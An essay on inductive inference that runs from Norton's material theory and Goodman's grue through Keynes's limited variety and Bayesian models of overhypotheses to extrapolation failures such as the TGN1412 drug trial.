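Norton's *The Material Theory of Induction Stated and Illustrated* (2014) applies the theory to Marie Curie's work on radium. Curie processed several tons of uranium ore residue and carried out several thousand crystallisations to obtain a few tenths of a gram of radium chloride. In her 1903 doctoral dissertation, she reported that its crystals look exactly like those of barium chloride. She gave the subject only a few sentences in 94 pages. Ten years later, the physicist Ernest Rutherford repeated her finding as a general fact about radium salts, although very little of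 the material existed.

If the number of instances were what mattered, Curie's crystals would have supported absurd conclusions equally well. Norton's examples include the claims that all radium chloride is in Paris and that Marie Curie prepared all of it.

Chemists knew what to generalise because they had spent a century finding out which features of crystals stay the same. The outward shape can vary, since table salt usually forms cubes but can form octahedra when urea is present. Crystallographers assign both shapes to the same system because they share an underlying symmetry, with three perpendicular axes of equal length. In the late eighteenth century the French mineralogist René Just Haüy began to develop a theory that the crystals of each substance are built from tiny blocks of a single shape. If he was right, the substance determines the crystal system, and one good crystal is enough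 to establish the system for every sample.

Haüy found that crystals of "heavy spar" from Sicily and from Derbyshire split along planes whose angles differed by three and a half degrees, more than his theory allowed for a single substance. This seemed to refute the theory, but the samples turned out to be two different substances, barium sulphate and strontium sulphate, as the theory implied.

Other exceptions were genuine. Carbon forms both graphite and diamond, and titanium oxide occurs as three distinct minerals. Because of this variation, which chemists call polymorphism, Norton weakens Haüy's principle to the claim that each crystalline substance *generally* has one characteristic form. The step from one crystal to all crystals, which was a deduction under the strict principle, then becomes an induction again. The main risk is that the substance has another form that nobody has seen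 yet.

Norton thinks Curie's wording avoided most of this risk. Chemists already knew that radium and barium are so alike chemically that they are hard to separate, and that chemically similar substances tend to form similar crystals. Curie compared the two chlorides instead of describing the shape of the radium crystals. If radium chloride had a second crystal form, barium chloride would probably have a matching one, and her comparison would still hold. Norton may be reading a lot of strategy into a brief remark, but he is surely right that her readers' confidence came from what they knew about barium and about crystals, since there was hardly any radium to study.

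### Likenesses that misled chemists

A reasonable inference can lead to a false conclusion. Norton's *What Powers Inductive Inference?* (2014) gives the example of a town where it has snowed every winter. People there have good reason to expect snow next winter if the climate is stable, even if none ends up falling, but not if the climate is warming. Chemists have made both reasonable inferences that turned out false and inferences that were unjustified from the start, often because the substances they compared were really alike, but in a way that didn't determine the property they inferred.

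Potassium, rubidium and caesium each have a single outer electron, which makes their chemical reactions very similar. In 1846 the German chemist Carl Plattner analysed a rare mineral called pollucite and found that the ingredients he had identified accounted for only about 93 per cent of its weight. The mineral contained caesium, which nobody had yet discovered, and Plattner had mistaken it for more familiar metals such as potassium. A caesium atom weighs more than three times as much as a potassium atom, so his figure for the metal was much too low. Robert Bunsen and Gustav Kirchhoff discovered caesium in 1860 and rubidium in 1861 by finding lines in their spectra that no known element produced. The reactions Plattner observed were good evidence of how the metal combines with other substances but poor evidence of its weight, because elements can have the same number of outer electrons and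 very different nuclei.

Antoine Lavoisier made a different mistake about acids. He found that sulphur, phosphorus and carbon combine with oxygen when they burn, and that the products form acids in water. He concluded that oxygen makes all acids acidic, and its name comes from the Greek for "acid maker". But hydrochloric acid, which he knew as muriatic acid, contains hydrogen and chlorine but no oxygen. Lavoisier supposed it contained oxygen that chemists had not yet managed to extract.

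In the draft chapter *The Material Theory of Induction* (2025), Norton traces this mistake to the old assumption that compounds inherit their properties from their elements. Textbooks had firmly rejected that assumption by the mid-nineteenth century. One pointed out that poisonous chlorine combines with sodium, a shiny metal, to form common salt. Lavoisier's acids did share an ingredient, but that doesn't guarantee the same properties. More experiments on sulphur and phosphorus could not have revealed the error, though the acid that could have revealed it was already well known.

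Lavoisier responded to muriatic acid much as Haüy's successors responded to heavy spar, by keeping the general rule and questioning what was in the sample. This was right for heavy spar but wrong for muriatic acid, and it would have been hard to tell in advance. Independent evidence about composition eventually distinguished the two cases. Chemists could show that the two spars contained different metals, but when Humphry Davy tried to extract oxygen from chlorine in the early nineteenth century, he found none.

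Even samples made of identical molecules can differ in important ways. When the HIV drug ritonavir went on sale in 1996, its manufacturer, Abbott Laboratories, knew of only one crystal form. In 1998 some capsules began to fail a routine test of how well the drug dissolved. The molecules had packed into a second, much less soluble crystal form, and Abbott had to withdraw the capsules and develop a new formulation. A drug's molecular structure determines how it acts once dissolved, but not how easily the solid dissolves.

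Ritonavir illustrates the risk that the word "generally" allows for in Norton's version of Haüy's principle. Chemists in the 1990s knew that many drugs have more than one crystal form. Two years of good batches did little to rule out another form of ritonavir, because Abbott had made them all in much the same way. A search under varied conditions would have been a better test, though even a thorough search can miss a form that rarely starts to grow.

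### Grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman devised a puzzle that makes it harder to say which properties we can generalise. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before some future time *T*, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. The evidence thus fits "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green". But if all emeralds are grue, those first examined after *T* will be blue.

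Determination rules don't solve this problem. If the type of gemstone determines its colour, one green emerald implies that all emeralds are green, but if the type determines whether a gemstone is grue, the same emerald implies that all emeralds are grue. Both arguments are valid. The two rules can't both be true if people examine only some emeralds before *T*, but looking at the emerald doesn't show which rule to use.

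"Grue" strikes many people at first as artificial because its definition mentions a time, but Goodman pointed out that the definition of "green" would mention one too if we started from different words. He introduced "bleen", which applies to things that are blue if examined before *T* and green if not. A person who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before *T*, and otherwise bleen". Goodman's own solution was that we should generalise with words that people have often used successfully in past generalisations. This gives the right answer about emeralds, but it seems to make the behaviour of gemstones depend on the history of language. Quine's answer, that green things are more nearly a kind than grue things are, avoids this problem but requires some way to tell which classes are kinds.

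Another reply is based on how we got the evidence. A green emerald in a museum would presumably still have been green if nobody had examined it, but then it would not have been grue. The emeralds in our sample are grue only because someone examined them, so we can't assume that unexamined emeralds are grue too. Similarly, a trawler crew who have only handled fish in nets can't conclude that all fish are in nets. This reply seems right as far as it goes. A defender of grue could still deny that the emerald would have been green anyway, but would have to claim that an emerald's colour is connected with whether people examine it.

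On Norton's theory, we should look at the facts about emeralds. They are beryl crystals, usually coloured by traces of chromium, which absorb some colours of light and let green through. Nothing we know about chromium suggests that the date an emerald is examined affects its colour. Norton adds that even if an appeal to natural kinds ruled out "grue", it would not be enough, because it doesn't show how strong an induction is. It would allow the inferences about bismuth and about the colour of crows alike, though they differ in strength.

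Someone could object that chromium can be described in the same peculiar way, as letting green light through in stones that people examine before *T* and blue light through in the rest. To stay consistent, the objector would also have to change the laws that explain how chromium absorbs light, then the laws behind those, and so on, until they had a complete alternative physics that agrees with ours about every observation so far. Norton's theory explains why nobody can add "grue" to ordinary mineralogy without changing the underlying laws. It doesn't refute the alternative physics, but no observation made before *T* could either. The puzzle is then no longer specific to emeralds and is very close to Hume's question of why we should expect the future to resemble the past.

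### What licenses the licensing facts?

The facts Norton relies on are themselves general. The claim that samples of an element have uniform properties covers far more samples than chemists have tested, so someone must have inferred it. By Norton's own theory, that inference needed another fact to justify it, and that fact needed another in turn.

In 2010 the philosophers John Worrall and Tom Kelly both published versions of this objection, which Norton quotes in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*. Worrall argued that the chain can't go on forever, so at some point people must have moved from particular observations to a universal claim. Kelly argued that just before anyone had any inductive knowledge, people would have had only their observations and whatever follows from them by deduction, and none of this could have justified a first step beyond the observations. Norton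 had suggested in 2003 that the chain might end in "brute facts of experience", but he has since described his early remarks about where it ends as inconsequential speculation.

Some philosophers hope to end the chain by appealing to natural kinds. Sankey, in *Induction and Natural Kinds Revisited*, returns to a solution he had offered twenty years earlier, which relies on Brian Ellis's theory that members of a kind share essential properties. If having 83 protons makes a metal bismuth and also gives it its melting point, then future bismuth must melt at the same temperature. Bassford, in *An Intuitive Solution to the Problem of Induction*, asks whether such solutions succeed. One difficulty is that a sceptic can accept Sankey's account of kinds and still ask how past samples show that the world contains them.

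Norton later answered that investigators can begin by assuming the fact they need. He calls this taking on an inductive debt, because they must then find independent support for the assumption. If they can't, they have to give up the assumption and everything that depends on it.

Norton's main example is again Lavoisier, who assumed that elements persist through chemical changes without breaking down. Lavoisier heated mercury in air to produce a red powder, then heated the powder more strongly and recovered the mercury and a gas, which weighed exactly as much as the powder had lost. Assuming that elements persist, he could identify the gas, oxygen, as an element because no known process broke it down. He then applied the same reasoning to water and to other compounds of metals. Once he had a long list of elements, compounds and reactions, it followed that elements are the substances that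 persist. Norton compares this to an arch, in which each side holds up the other. The assumption that compounds inherit their properties from their elements never gained this kind of support, and chemists abandoned it.

Support arranged like an arch is still circular, and circular arguments can support almost anything. Norton discusses the philosopher Wesley Salmon's example of a fortune-teller who looks into a crystal ball to find out whether crystal balls are reliable and sees that they are. Norton replies that circles are harmful only if they lead to contradictions or leave the matter undecided. The fortune-teller's circle leaves it undecided, because countless other methods could be justified in the same way. The circles in a mature science are much larger and include many separate observations. In a lecture in the winter of 1862–63, for instance, the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz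 defended the conservation of energy by discussing falling weights, steam engines, chemical reactions and electric currents. Each involved its own experiments, and a failure in any of them would have counted against the law.

Mutual support isn't enough to choose between rival theories, though, as Norton's history of chemistry shows. Joseph Priestley also assumed that elements persist, but he thought that mercury lost a substance called phlogiston when it turned into red powder, and that heating the powder restored it. The claims in his system also supported one another. Chemists preferred Lavoisier's system because he could isolate oxygen and account for its weight, while Priestley never managed to isolate phlogiston.

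Gerhard Schurz and Paul Thorn continued the criticism in 2019 and 2020, arguing that each licensing fact would need a more general one behind it, so the series could have no satisfactory end. Norton answered that they had misdescribed his theory, because support in science doesn't come only from more general facts. For example, chemists established the conservation of mass, and physicists established the conservation of energy. Once Einstein had shown that mass and energy are equivalent, the evidence for each law also supported the other, without either law having to be more general.

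This is a good answer to Schurz and Thorn, but Kelly's objection is harder to dismiss. Norton gives a believable account of how a science can start from guesses and become well supported. But the guesses weren't knowledge when people made them, and all the later support relies on further inferences of the same sort. Norton holds that whether an inference is good depends on whether the fact that licenses it is true, and he treats whether anyone can know that it is good as a separate question. If samples of an element really are uniform, then chemists who generalise from one piece of bismuth are reasoning well, even if they can't prove it to a sceptic. The philosopher Elliott Sober had proposed a similar view of background theories in 1988 but drew a less optimistic conclusion. He thought Hume's argument was faulty but Hume's scepticism was correct.

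Norton thinks Sober went wrong by assuming that support must be hierarchical. But the claims of a chemistry built on grue-like properties would also support one another, and they would fit every experiment that Lavoisier or Curie performed. Norton's theory explains well why someone who accepts ordinary chemistry should trust a generalization from one sample of bismuth more than one from a thousand crows. It is much less clear that the theory gives a reason to accept ordinary chemistry to someone who doubts that any past observation is a guide to the future.

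## How do we learn how alike the members of a class are?

Mill thought black swans were easier to believe in than men with heads beneath their shoulders, because experience of other animals shows that colour varies more than anatomy. We can reason the same way about an unfamiliar class, by finding out how much the members of similar classes differ and expecting its members to differ about as much.

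Nelson Goodman illustrated this with bags of marbles. Suppose we empty several bags from a stack and find that some hold only black marbles and the rest only white ones. If we then draw a single black marble from a new bag, we will probably conclude that all the marbles in it are black. This conclusion relies on the claim that every bag in the stack is uniform in colour, which Goodman called an overhypothesis. It is a determination rule of the kind Davies and Russell described, since the bag determines the colour of its marbles but we have to draw one to find out which colour.

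Davies and Russell mostly left open how people learn such rules. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007) gave one answer in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*. They showed how a person could use ordinary probability theory to learn from earlier bags how mixed the next one is likely to be.

### Marbles in bags

Let *p* be the proportion of black marbles in a large bag. If black and white are equally common in the stack as a whole, the model's prior for *p* is a Beta(*a*, *a*) distribution, in which the probability density at *p* is proportional to

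*p*ᵃ⁻¹(1 − *p*)ᵃ⁻¹

The positive number *a* measures how mixed the bags are. When *a* is small, almost every bag is nearly all one colour. When *a* is 1, every proportion is equally likely, as Laplace assumed. When *a* is large, almost every bag is close to an even mixture.

The chance that the first marble is black is the average value of *p*, which is 1/2. The chance that the first two are both black is the average value of *p*², which for this distribution is (*a* + 1)/(2(2*a* + 1)). Dividing the second chance by the first gives the probability that the next marble is black after one black marble:

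(*a* + 1)/(2*a* + 1)

The person reasons as if they had already seen *a* black marbles and *a* white ones from this bag, so the new black marble makes *a* + 1 black out of 2*a* + 1.

| Earlier bags | *a* | Chance that the next marble is black |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all one colour | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Every mixture equally common | 1 | 0.67 |
| Evenly mixed | 50 | 0.50 |

The middle row is the rule of succession after one success. As *a* grows without limit, the chance falls to one half. Broad found the same value for two colours in *The Principles of Problematic Induction* when he assumed that each counter's colour was independent of the others.

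The difference is much greater for a long run of marbles. After one black marble, the chance that the next thousand are all black is about 93 per cent if *a* is 0.01, but only 0.2 per cent if *a* is 1. Someone who starts with *a* = 1 and knows nothing about other bags would have to draw nearly 13,000 black marbles in a row to be as confident as someone with *a* = 0.01 is after one.

That person's confidence is justified only if earlier bags provide good evidence that *a* is small. The chance that two marbles from the same bag match is also (*a* + 1)/(2*a* + 1), so we can estimate *a* by drawing pairs. For example, if three quarters of a large number of pairs match, *a* is about a half.

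Suppose we draw two marbles from each of ten bags, and all ten pairs match. The chance of this is about 91 per cent if *a* is 0.01, 1.7 per cent if it is 1 and 0.1 per cent if it is 50. If we thought these three values equally likely beforehand, the probability that *a* is 0.01 is now 98 per cent. If we then draw one black marble from an eleventh bag, the chance that the next one from that bag is black is also about 98 per cent, averaged over the three values.

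How much we learn about the uniformity of bags depends on how we spread our draws. Twenty black marbles from one bag would favour *a* = 0.01 over *a* = 1 by only about ten to one, whereas ten matching pairs from ten bags would favour it by about fifty to one. One marble from each of twenty bags would not help, because we would never see whether two marbles from the same bag match. In simulations with 64 marbles from uniform bags, Kemp and colleagues also found that their model learnt most about how uniform bags are in general when it received two marbles from each of 32 bags.

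In the full model, *a* can take any positive value, and the model estimates the overall proportion of each colour at the same time. Its estimates for bags in general can be fairly certain even when its estimate for any one bag is not. In one simulation, the model was given two marbles from each of 32 bags, and 22 of the pairs were mixed. Two marbles are little evidence about a particular bag, but together the pairs were good evidence that most bags were mixed.

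### How children learn that shape matters

Experiments provide evidence that people learn overhypotheses. Kemp and colleagues describe a study in which Linda Smith and other psychologists taught 17-month-old children four invented categories, using only two objects from each. The two objects in a category had the same shape but differed in size, texture and colour, and an experimenter gave them a name such as "zup". After eight weeks, the children saw an object from a new category and had to choose another of the same kind from three objects, one matching it in shape, one in texture and one in colour. They chose the one that matched in shape 70 per cent of the time, and 65 per cent in a repeat of the experiment, when guessing would have given 33 per cent. Children don't normally do this even at 19 months. The training also helped the children learn more names for real objects.

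The children had learnt something more general than the four shapes. Similarly, someone who has seen only black bags and white bags might learn that every bag is a single colour, or only that every bag is all black or all white. If they draw a green marble from a new bag, the first belief implies that the rest are green, but the second gives them no basis for predicting the rest.

The model reproduced these results, but not those of another group of children, who saw the same pairs of objects without hearing names for them. These children did not go on to choose by shape in new categories, although the model predicts that they would if they understood which objects belonged together. Kemp and colleagues suggest that the children may not have understood this, but it is also possible that children learn the rule about shape only in connection with names.

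Children also have to learn which classes the rule covers. Shape is a good guide to whether something is a cup but a poor guide to whether something is jam, which can take any shape. A second version of the model sorts classes into groups and learns separately how much each group varies. After two examples from each of two solid and two non-solid classes, it grouped the solid classes together and the non-solid classes together. It then matched a new solid object by shape and a new substance by material. This partly answers Mill's difficulty about finding the right description, because the way classes vary helps to show which of them belong together. But the researchers had already chosen shape, material, size and solidity as the features the model would compare.

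### One member of an unfamiliar tribe

Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983), in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, studied whether adults take differences of this kind into account. They asked people to imagine exploring an island and coming across an unfamiliar chemical element, bird or tribe. They told them that 1, 3 or 20 samples had a certain property and asked them to estimate how many of the rest would have it too.

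The questions about the tribe, called the Barratos, are the most useful here because they involved two properties of the same people. After hearing about one man who was brown-skinned and obese, participants concluded that most Barratos were brown but gave a much lower estimate for obesity. When asked why, participants often answered that members of a tribe share a skin colour but vary in weight. The sample was the same for both properties, so its size can't explain the difference.

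To apply their model to this task, Kemp and colleagues replaced the bags with 20 imaginary tribes and gave it data on 20 members of each. Within each tribe, everyone had the same skin colour, but the obesity rate was 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent. Given data on one brown-skinned member of a new tribe, the model predicted that about 99 per cent of that tribe would be brown-skinned. A version that could not learn from other tribes predicted 75 per cent, and would have given the same answer for obesity.

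We can estimate how observations change the expected obesity rate by using a Beta distribution with the same average and spread as the four rates, Beta(3.5, 10.5). The person then reasons as if they had already seen 3.5 obese members of the new tribe and 10.5 others. Seeing one obese member raises the expected rate from 25 to 30 per cent, seeing three raises it to 38 per cent, and seeing 20 raises it to 69 per cent. Repeated trial can therefore still teach the person a lot about the tribe's obesity rate, but very little about its skin colour.

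The model shows that people could have learnt this from other tribes, but not that they did. Its data were invented, and few participants can have surveyed 20 tribes. They may have relied on what they knew about causes, such as that skin colour is largely inherited and weight depends partly on diet. They could also have been wrong about the Barratos, since a tribe that had taken in settlers from several places might vary widely in skin colour. Anyone learning from other classes has to assume that the new class is like them, just as someone drawing a marble has to assume that the new bag comes from the same stack.

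### Hippos, rhinos and hamsters

Psychologists have also studied how people generalise between familiar kinds of animal when they know nothing about the property. In *Category-based induction* (1990), Osherson, Wilkie and colleagues examined arguments such as "Grizzly bears love onions, therefore all bears love onions", and counted an argument as strong if believing the premise led people to believe the conclusion. They proposed that an argument is stronger when the animals in the premises are more similar to those in the conclusion. They also proposed that it is stronger when the animals in the premises better cover the smallest familiar category that includes all the animals mentioned. They cover it well if most of its members are similar to at least one animal in the premises.

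Suppose hippos and rhinos both need vitamin K for the liver to function. People consider this weaker evidence that all mammals need it than the same fact about hippos and hamsters. Rhinos are much like hippos, so they add little evidence about other mammals, whereas hamsters are similar to many small mammals that are unlike hippos.

Coverage also explains why inferences can be stronger in one direction than the other, even though similarity is the same in both directions. Sparrows resemble more birds than penguins do, so a discovery about sparrows is better evidence about birds in general. It therefore supports a conclusion about penguins more strongly than a discovery about penguins supports one about sparrows.

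Heit (2000) reviewed the experimental evidence and concluded that the main influences on generalisation include similarity, typical examples, a larger number of examples and greater diversity. People also generalise more readily to a category whose members are alike, as the participants did with the Barratos' skin colour. But there was only weak evidence that children pay attention to the number of examples, and mixed evidence about whether diversity affects them. Too much diversity may not help even adults.

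Later work has refined the result about typical examples. For most animals the typical member is close to the average, but for some categories the best example is an extreme. The best example of a diet food, for instance, might have no calories. In experiments with natural and artificial categories, *Reevaluating the determinants of category-based induction* found that people generalise most from the average member, even when an ideal member represents the category better. This makes sense for learning about the other members, since most of them are closer to the average than to the ideal.

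These patterns are reliable among American college students, but some are less reliable in other groups, possibly because students know little about most animals and plants and so rely on general similarity. A gardener who hears that two very different plants have the same disease may know that both grow beside the same river, and conclude that the disease spreads through the water. She would then have no reason to expect it in every plant. She can reasonably ignore the plants' diversity, though this would be a mistake for someone who knew only how similar they were.

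### When likeness misleads

Similarity is a poor guide when it has no connection with the property being predicted. Nisbett and colleagues describe a study by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people predicted the average grades of a student who had scored higher than 90 per cent of others on some measure. People predicted grades well above average, and about equally high, whether the measure was the grades themselves, a test of concentration or a test of sense of humour, even though they didn't regard a sense of humour as a good sign of academic ability. They seem to have matched one high score with another, without allowing for how weakly the two are related.

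In another of Kahneman and Tversky's problems, one hospital has 15 births a day and another has 45. People were asked which hospital would have more days when at least 60 per cent of the babies were boys. Most thought the number would be the same, and the rest were divided about evenly between the hospitals. If boys and girls are equally likely, this happens on about 30 per cent of days at the smaller hospital and about 12 per cent at the larger. People judged by how close 60 per cent is to half, which is the same for both hospitals, and didn't consider that small samples vary more.

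People have some sense of chance but apply it selectively, and they are more likely to apply it when the part that chance plays is easy to see. Nisbett and colleagues pointed out that a person who says "I can't understand it" about having nine grandchildren, all boys, sounds reasonable, but would sound odd saying it about three. The probability of all boys is 1 in 512 for nine grandchildren and 1 in 8 for three.

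People can also underestimate how alike others are. Nisbett and Eugene Borgida told people about an experiment in which participants heard someone in another room apparently having an epileptic seizure. Most participants helped late or not at all. But people who knew this were no less likely than people who didn't to predict that a particular participant would help quickly, and just as likely to blame an unhelpful participant's personality. They attributed each participant's behaviour to individual character, although the results suggested that the situation had led most participants to act in much the same way.

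Scientists have also made too much of a resemblance. Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, repeats Jevons's story that the Dutch astronomer Christiaan Huygens thought Saturn could have only one moon, because that moon, Jupiter's four known moons and our own made six, a perfect number. Astronomers found a second moon of Saturn in 1671. Keynes warned against calling such arguments unreasonable merely because their conclusions were false, and he was right that we should judge them on the evidence of the time. But nothing Huygens knew about how moons form connected their number with perfection, so his argument was weak even before astronomers found the second moon.

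### Why eggs should come from different places

Hume asked how a hundred identical trials with eggs could support a conclusion that one trial did not. Keynes replied that the trials should not have been identical. If Hume had compared eggs from the town and the country, and from January and June, he might have found that eggs can be good or bad however alike they look.

Keynes called the features that all the examined cases share the positive analogy, and those in which they differ the negative analogy. Suppose every egg we have eaten was fresh, came from a country farm and tasted good. This evidence is equally consistent with all eggs tasting good, only country eggs tasting good, or only fresh eggs tasting good. Another good fresh egg from the country would not rule out any of these. A good fresh egg from a town would rule out the possibility that only country eggs taste good, but it could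 still be that only fresh eggs do.

A single well-chosen case can be more valuable than many that resemble one another. Keynes gave the example of Newton's theory of the solar system, which sailors and astronomers confirmed many thousands of times a day when they used predictions from the *Nautical Almanac*. He thought that even here most of the support came from the great variety of circumstances in which the predictions succeeded. If we knew exactly how the cases differed, we wouldn't need to count them. We count because we usually don't know, and each additional case may differ from the others in a way we haven't noticed.

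An argument is also stronger if its conclusion claims less. Hume expected all eggs to taste the same, but not to be equally nourishing. The claim that they taste the same and are equally nourishing can't be more probable than the claim that they taste the same. It is also safer to generalise about fresh hens' eggs than about all eggs, because the narrower class contains fewer possible exceptions.

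Keynes's formula for the probability of a generalisation shows how variety and number are connected. Let *p*₀ be the probability of the generalisation before we examine any cases, and let *q*ₙ be the chance that *n* cases would all fit it even if it were false. The probability after *n* successes is then

*p*₀/(*p*₀ + (1 − *p*₀)*q*ₙ)

Suppose *p*₀, the prior probability of a generalisation, is one in a thousand. If the cases are so similar that each new one would have a 90 per cent chance of fitting a false generalisation, we need 66 successes to make the generalisation more likely than not. If the cases are varied enough to reduce that chance to 50 per cent, we need only ten. A new case that would certainly fit whether the generalisation is true or false adds no support for it. This was Keynes's answer to Hume's question about a hundred identical trials.

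Keynes's account is convincing about rival explanations that someone has thought of, or that happen to vary among the cases, but we can never vary everything. Abbott's many batches of ritonavir differed in date and in who took them, but they were alike in how the company had made them, which was the respect that mattered. All past cases are also alike in being past, which no future case is. Keynes answered that mere position in time or space can't make a difference to anything else. January eggs may taste different from June eggs because of the temperature or the hens' feed, but not because of the date itself. He thought we simply see that this is so, and he admitted that it was hard to base the belief on experience.

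### Limited variety

The formula gives a generalisation no support if *p*₀ is zero, so Keynes needed a reason to think that some generalisations have a positive probability from the start. He proposed the limitation of independent variety, the assumption that an object's countless properties all arise from a limited number of underlying ones. The colour, density and melting point of a metal, for example, might all depend on the structure of its atoms. Properties that arise from the same source form a group, and any object that has the source will have the whole group.

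Suppose that the properties of metals arise from ten sources, and that each property depends on one of them and is equally likely to depend on any. Then two properties chosen at random have a one in ten chance of depending on the same source. With a thousand sources, the chance is one in a thousand. Both chances are above zero, so varied instances can raise them as far as we like. If the number of sources were unlimited, we might have no positive probability to start from.

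Keynes saw that generalizing from observed cases requires more than the assumption that nature is uniform. The same causes might always have the same effects, but if objects that differed slightly in shape or size obeyed entirely different laws, we could predict nothing about a new object from those we had examined. Scientists also assume that the parts of a complicated situation mostly have separate effects, which stay the same when the other parts change.

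Limited variety alone doesn't justify a claim about all members of a class, because the same visible property can have more than one source. Gold and brass are both yellow and shiny, but they dissolve in different acids. To generalise about all members, we must also assume there is some chance that the property we start from has only one source. Keynes found this assumption so arbitrary that he suggested we should usually conclude only that any given crow is probably black, not that all crows probably are.

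Limited variety is itself a general claim about the world, and we have examined only a small part of the world. If we support it by citing the repetition in our experience, we seem to be using induction to justify induction. Keynes replied that this need not be circular. If limited variety has some positive probability before we consider the evidence, experience can raise that probability as it can for any other hypothesis. The argument is circular only if we also derive the small initial probability from experience.

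Keynes thought we know that starting point directly, through our acquaintance with the objects. He compared it to knowing, from seeing yellow and understanding the word "colour", that yellow is a colour. This is not very persuasive, since a person can understand what a metal is without knowing whether its properties have ten sources or infinitely many. Keynes wrote that he did not claim to have given "any perfectly adequate reason" for accepting his theory.

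The marble model has a similar limitation. A person can learn from earlier bags how uniform the next one is likely to be, but must start with some prior for *a*. Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that the top-level prior must come from somewhere else, and hope it can be simple enough that nobody objects to it. Theirs is fairly modest, because it allows bags to be uniform or thoroughly mixed, and the evidence determines which is more likely. But it also assumes that colour is worth comparing. If the model had recorded whether emeralds were grue instead of green, it would have learnt just as quickly that gemstones of one type are uniform in that respect.

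## When does a finding in one population hold in another?

Suppose a drug raises the recovery rate by 25 percentage points in Los Angeles but by only 18 points in New York. Researchers run a trial in Los Angeles, giving the drug to 100 people and a placebo to another 100. Chance could easily shift their estimate by 13 points either way, so they would typically report a range of about 12 to 38 points. With 10,000 people in each group, the range would typically shrink to about 24 to 26 points. The larger trial gives a much better estimate for Los Angeles, but its range no longer includes the true figure for New York, 18 points.

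Enrolling more people reduces errors due to chance, but the seven-point gap comes from a difference between the cities. Repeating the trial in Chicago and Houston would be more useful because it would show how much cities tend to differ, just as drawing marbles from several bags shows how much the bags differ.

Philosophers call applying a finding from one population to another "extrapolation". Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, notes that social scientists call the same problem "external validity". The problem is most serious when researchers can't safely experiment on the population they care about, which is why they usually test new drugs on animals first.

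### The TGN1412 trial

T cells are white blood cells that help direct the immune system. They normally need two signals to become active, one of them through a surface molecule called CD28. The German company TeGenero developed TGN1412, an antibody that could activate T cells through CD28 alone. In rodents, similar antibodies mainly multiplied regulatory T cells, which restrain immune attacks, so the company hoped TGN1412 could treat autoimmune diseases and some blood cancers.

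TeGenero had a good reason for testing the antibody on macaques. The antibody binds about as strongly to the CD28 of macaques as to that of humans, but only weakly to that of rodents (Attarwala 2010, *TGN1412*). The company also maintained that the outer part of CD28 is identical in macaques and humans. Attarwala cites a later claim that the relevant stretch differs by up to 4 per cent, but Waibler, Sender and colleagues (2008), in *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies*, describe the parts of the molecule outside and inside the cell as completely conserved between the species.

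Macaques received up to 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, once a week for four weeks. They had moderate rises in some cytokines, the proteins that immune cells use to signal to one another, but showed no signs of illness.

In *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*, Sims explains how these results led to the dose for the first human trial. Adjusted for body size, 50 milligrams per kilogram in a macaque corresponds to about 16 in a person. Dividing by the usual safety factor of 10 would have given 1.6. TeGenero used a factor of 160, which gave 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, one five-hundredth of what the macaques had tolerated.

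On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men took part in the trial at a private unit on the site of Northwick Park Hospital in London. Six received TGN1412 and two a placebo, with infusions 10 minutes apart. The doctors who treated the six men reported their cases in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006). Five of the men developed severe headaches, typically about an hour after the infusion. Their blood pressure then fell, and within 16 hours all six were critically ill with failing lungs and kidneys and abnormal blood clotting. T cells had released huge quantities of cytokines, which caused inflammation throughout the body. All six survived, but the two worst affected needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days, and one had patches of dead tissue on his fingers and toes.

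A chemist who got such a surprising result would first suspect the sample. Regulators tested antibody from the same batch and found no contamination. They also found no errors in how the company had made it or how staff had given it. The men had received the same antibody as the macaques, and it had bound to the same molecule.

### The right target on the wrong cells

Waibler and colleagues compared how human and macaque T cells responded to TGN1412 in the laboratory. In human T cells, it caused a long-lasting rise in calcium, an early sign of activation, and the cells then produced large amounts of cytokines. Macaque T cells did not show the same rise in calcium.

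Eastwood, Findlay and colleagues (2010), in *Monoclonal antibody TGN1412 trial failure explained by species differences in CD28 expression*, found a likely reason. Earlier infections leave effector memory T cells ready to respond quickly. In humans, the main group of these cells carries CD28 and releases cytokines when TGN1412 binds to it. In the species that TeGenero used for safety tests, the corresponding cells have no CD28, so the antibody couldn't activate them. Pallardy and Hünig (2010), in *Primate testing of TGN1412*, describe the same difference.

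The similarity between the species was therefore real, but it supported only a conclusion about binding. If two species have the same CD28 molecule, a drug should bind to it equally well in both, but the species may still differ in which cells carry the molecule and how those cells respond. TeGenero had a sound determination rule for binding but needed one for the release of cytokines.

The safety factor could not make up for this. Dividing the dose by 160 protects people who are up to 160 times as sensitive as macaques, but only if the drug has the same kind of effect in both species. If the dangerous cells in macaques can't respond at all, testing even an enormous dose in them can't show how little would be dangerous in a person. Sims used the number of T cells in the blood, the number of CD28 molecules on each and the strength of binding to estimate that the human dose, though far smaller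 than the macaques', would occupy about 90 per cent of the CD28. Sims's alternative method, which starts from the smallest dose likely to have any effect, gave 0.001 milligrams per kilogram, a hundredth of the human dose.

Giving the drug to one volunteer would have revealed a danger that testing a thousand more macaques would not. Suntharalingam and colleagues were struck by how similarly all six men reacted, which makes it very unlikely that the first man dosed would have escaped harm by chance. Gordon Duff, who chaired the government's expert group on the trial, told the NZ Herald that the disaster would not have happened under the group's recommendations, which included a lower dose and a gap between volunteers. He said one person might still have fallen ill, but less severely.

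Tests on human cells would also have helped, but only under the right conditions. Attarwala reports that TGN1412 had passed conventional tests on human white blood cells. After the trial, researchers fixed the antibody to a surface before adding the cells, which then multiplied and released large amounts of cytokines, according to *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412*. The earlier tests used cells from the right species but left out something that happens in the body.

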